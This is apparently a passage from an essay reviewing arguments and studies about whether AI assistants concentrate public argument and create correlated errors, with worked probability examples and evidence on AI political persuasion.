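Ideally, the marketplace offers a representative sample of arguments, with all the central ones on every side and weaker or less central ones in proportion. For Joan's tax, the sample would include both the fairness argument and the reply that investors take risks that wage earners don't. If everyone in town heard only the case for the tax, the supply would be unrepresentative even if the whole case was true. McKenna admits that people will disagree about what counts as representative, since supporters of the tax will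 probably think there are more good arguments for it than opponents do.

He argues that AI could distort this supply because it produces arguments much faster than people do, and because very few companies have the money, computers and expertise to build such systems. Together, these facts could let a handful of companies decide which arguments the public hears.

This would be a problem even if the companies meant well. Suppose one of them thinks the argument about risk is weak, and trains its assistant to leave out weak arguments. A million people then ask about the tax and get accurate answers that never mention risk. If the company has misjudged the argument, few of those people will be able to notice. A canvasser who made the same mistake would leave the argument out of only a few hundred conversations.

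Someone can accept the symmetry argument and still share McKenna's worry, because the worry doesn't require AI to be less accurate than people. But it does depend on AI companies controlling what their systems argue, and a campaign that pays to use a model can tell it which side to take. There are also far more models than companies at the frontier. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mention a public leaderboard that hosts over 2,000. Having many models is reassuring only if they differ in what they say.

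In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the variety of arguments made by people and by AI models. They took 195 debates from the New York Times, for which people had written 1,039 short essays, and had models from five companies write essays on the same questions. They counted a main argument as unique if no other essay in a sample of the same size made substantially the same one. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' typical arguments. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but not trying to make everything sterile. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while others wrote about religious purification, advertising and differences between cultures.

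Part of this gap probably exists because the newspaper invited its writers, presumably hoping they would disagree. Nine random Americans might have repeated each other more. But a concentrated source doesn't have to be narrow, since this single newspaper published a wider range of arguments than five companies' models produced.

The models did better when the researchers asked for variety, and each produced about half of the human arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. This is fairly close to McKenna's ideal, which requires the central arguments but only some of the marginal ones. So the models can supply a representative sample, but someone who asks one assistant one question probably won't get it.

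### Understanding the other side

McKenna also considers what he calls the Millian argument, after John Stuart Mill. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He thought that someone who can't answer the other side's reasons, or doesn't know them, has no grounds for preferring her own view.

McKenna suspects that this asks too much of individuals. Joan can reasonably support the tax without knowing every objection to it, as long as she can rely on other people who understand the objections. But she can't do that if nobody in her society understands them.

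AI could cause this by writing digests. In the past, if Joan wanted a summary of the other country's accounts, somebody had to read them and came to understand them. Now a chatbot can summarise the accounts without anyone reading them. People might end up with conclusions whose reasons nobody remembers, which Mill called "dead dogmas".

A small change in individual habits could have a large effect on the town. Suppose each of its 1,000 residents has a 1% chance of reading the accounts, independently of the others. Then somebody will almost certainly read them. If digests reduce each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance that nobody reads the accounts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

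McKenna has mixed views on the Millian argument. He agrees that getting a digest of almost anything within minutes is a momentous change, comparable to the invention of writing. But he doesn't see why it would make people stop constructing arguments or examining evidence for themselves, and without an explanation he finds the argument a bit alarmist. The calculation has the same weakness, because people don't read accounts at random. Accountants and journalists read them for a living, and opponents of the tax have a motive to look for mistakes. Chatbots can also explain the other side's reasons to people who would never have looked for them.

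Yang and colleagues describe two processes that could fill part of the gap in the Millian argument. One is cognitive offloading, in which people leave mental work to a machine and may lose the ability to do it. The other is a feedback loop, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output and the range of ideas narrows. These processes could reduce the number of people who understand an issue, but the argument needs the stronger claim that too few would be left for everyone else to rely on.

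### A thousand people and one adviser

People can all make the same factual mistake even if they hear arguments from every side. Suppose a thousand people want to know whether investment fell in the other country. Each asks a different adviser, and each adviser is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. About 200 people will end up with the wrong answer, and the majority will almost always be right.

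Now suppose they all ask one AI system, which is also wrong 20% of the time. The expected number of people with the wrong answer is still 0.2 × 1,000, or 200. But since everyone gets the same answer, there is an 80% chance that nobody is wrong and a 20% chance that all 1,000 are, with nobody left to correct them.

Joan's risk of being wrong is 20% in both cases, so believing the AI system is no less rational than believing a separate adviser. But with the AI system, she loses the benefit of comparing answers with other people. If she asks five neighbours who each used a different adviser and goes with the majority, she will be right about 94% of the time. If they all used the same system, she will be right 80% of the time, however many of them she asks.

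How much this matters depends on what people do with their beliefs. If each person with the wrong answer makes one bad investment, both arrangements do the same harm on average. But if the town votes based on those beliefs, the majority will almost always believe the truth when people have separate advisers, while it will believe a falsehood one time in five when everyone relies on a single system.

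A single source has advantages too. If a journalist discovers that the system is wrong, its developer can correct it for everyone at once, while 200 mistaken advisers would each need correcting. Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring discrimination may be easier to detect if every firm uses the same algorithm. They reject most objections to relying on one algorithm, but accept that several different algorithms can draw on more information than one of the same quality. They reply that a single system could combine several algorithms. If a system asked the thousand independent advisers and reported the majority's answer, everyone could safely use it. They aren't sure that combining systems is practical, though, and it would help much less if the systems made the same mistakes.

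Most people are between these extremes, because they can choose from several popular AI systems. The table adds two cases in which about a third of the town uses each of three systems. In one, the systems' errors are independent. In the other, the systems all give the same answer on half of all questions, because they learned it from the same sources, and answer independently on the rest. Every adviser and system is wrong 20% of the time.

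| Whom people ask | Expected number wrong | Chance that most are wrong | Chance that all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand independent advisers | 200 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Three independent systems | 200 | 10% | 0.8% |
| Three systems with shared sources | 200 | 15% | 10% |
| One system | 200 | 20% | 20% |

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one set of questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among them at random. Across 349 models on a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.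 Better models may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in common.

These percentages can't go directly into the table, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. When fifteen models voted on legal questions, the majority was wrong about 16% of the time. If each model had been right only 75% of the time but their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong less than 2% of the time. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

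So many of the models were often wrong at once, as in the worked example, but they were hardly ever all wrong. Someone using a different model would usually have had the right answer. It would be hard to tell who, since the majority answer was not a reliable guide, and the best single model was right more often than the vote.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a serious objection to many measurements of this kind. Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of questions that Kim, Garg and colleagues had used, allowing for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. But they also found that this adjustment can hide a real problem. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard, and the analysis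 attributes the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether difficulty or a shared blind spot was the right explanation.

Everyone in the town who asks will get the wrong answer under either explanation of the shared errors, but which explanation is right matters a great deal for the symmetry argument. People also get hard questions wrong, so if difficulty explains the shared errors, a thousand human advisers would also tend to be wrong together, and the example understates how much their errors overlap.

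*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) dealt with part of this problem by allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. It still found more shared errors among 38 models than chance would produce. It also measured how differently the models write by testing how little one model's text helps to compress another's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Using different models therefore gives some protection, but less than independent errors would.

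People also share errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who judged cancer cases without AI were right 77.8% of the time individually and 82.1% as a committee. If their errors had been independent, the committee would have been right 87.4% of the time. People who had used AI on earlier cases and then worked alone did better, and in one version of the training they also shared fewer errors, so using AI doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike.

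It is unclear whether AI systems share more errors than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, which weakens the comparison. Spiro also defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 even if they shared only a lack of knowledge about the events.

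Spiro also found that the topics on which the models went wrong resembled those on which people had gone wrong before ChatGPT existed. With only five topics, this is weak evidence, but it makes sense that models would learn people's mistakes from what people have written.

### Older monopolies and new rivals

A defender of the symmetry argument can reply that concentrated sources are not new. Many villages once heard about right and wrong from a single church, so one preacher's mistake could spread to the whole village. Later, a few broadcasters supplied much of the news for whole countries.

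McKenna could accept this, since he thinks we should worry about persuasive AI for roughly the same reasons people already worry about a few technology companies controlling what we see online. The reply shows that the harm comes from concentration, which can happen without AI, but concentrated AI could still cause it. We also don't know which kind of source is worse. Rivals can answer a broadcast more easily than a private conversation, but Joan can ask an assistant for the case against the tax, which she couldn't do during a sermon.

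To support the reply, researchers would have to show that people who rely on assistants hear roughly as many sides as people who rely on newspapers or broadcasters. *Argument Collapse* provides some evidence that they hear fewer, but it compares models with a newspaper feature that set out to include different views.

Another reply is that rival systems will offset each other. If one campaign's chatbot argues for the tax and another's argues against it, voters may hear both sides. This works best when the campaigns have similar resources and reach the same voters. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections, and that over 90% of that money supported Republicans. Evenly matched campaigns still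 can't correct a mistake that both their systems make.

Joan could also ask several systems herself. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw predictions from three AI systems usually became more accurate, whether or not the systems agreed. With five systems, people gained nothing when the systems were almost evenly split.

Agreement between systems can mislead people too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that a panel that is unanimously wrong looks just like one that is unanimously right. Suppose Joan asks the three systems in the table a yes-or-no question and they all agree. She should be about 98% confident in the answer if their errors are independent, but only about 86% confident if they have shared sources. Someone who doesn't know about the shared sources would trust the agreement too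 much.

Frequent disagreement, by contrast, can be a good sign. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will disagree with the rest on about 61% of questions, though the majority will almost always be right. A group of AI systems that disagreed much less than this on equally difficult questions would probably share errors.

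### Persuasion outside experiments

The most direct reply is that AI persuasion doesn't seem to have changed much in the real world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI can out-persuade experts in experiments, but finds no sign of it in elections or on social media. His evidence includes:

- **Advertising.** Campaigns acknowledged that their AI-generated advertisements in the midterms weren't very effective.
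- **Chatbots.** One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages. Of these, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.
- **Polls.** Republicans did most of the spending on AI advertisements, so if these had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
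- **Foreign propaganda.** OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts, because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments have agreed to pay attention, whereas a campaign first has to win voters' attention. At the response rates he reports, a chatbot that texted 100,000 voters would have long conversations with 170 to 340 of them.

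Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks attention is the main bottleneck, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI, or 10,000 without it. That is a modest advantage for a technology that can write arguments almost for free. Durability is also a problem, since most of the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured had gone within five to ten months.

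This is a good objection to part of McKenna's argument. A company can produce a million arguments that nobody reads, so dominating the supply doesn't mean deciding what people hear. But some of the evidence is weak. Most of the midterm spending went on advertisements, including one that showed Democrats hiding in a Trojan horse, whereas the experiments that found large effects used conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so a low response rate may be weak evidence about persuasion. Polls go wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. We also don't know how well later advertisements will work. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told NPR that by 2028 voters won't be able to tell AI advertisements from others.

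Tadepalli's conclusion would be doubtful if a campaign sent a chatbot to randomly chosen voters and won noticeably more of their votes, or if the side that used more AI persuasion repeatedly did better than its polls predicted. Simon's would be doubtful if campaigns could use AI to win attention cheaply, or if AI's effects began to last. So far, there is little evidence either way. According to Hindustan Times' *Could AI tilt the outcome of elections?*, an international panel found that people had used AI in four out of five elections in 2024, but whether it affected the results was still an open question.

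General-purpose assistants are a harder case for both writers because their users have already chosen to pay attention. If Joan asks an assistant about the tax, nobody has to get her to open a text message. She may also ask it about politics every week, which could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Tadepalli limits his claim to political campaigns and social media, so a popular assistant could spread a slant or a shared mistake that his evidence would not show.

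Spiro looked for this kind of spread among users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, users' forecasts moved towards what AI models would later predict. But the forecasts also moved towards the truth, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence. These users were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' predictions. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 1,300 questions with equally variable data.
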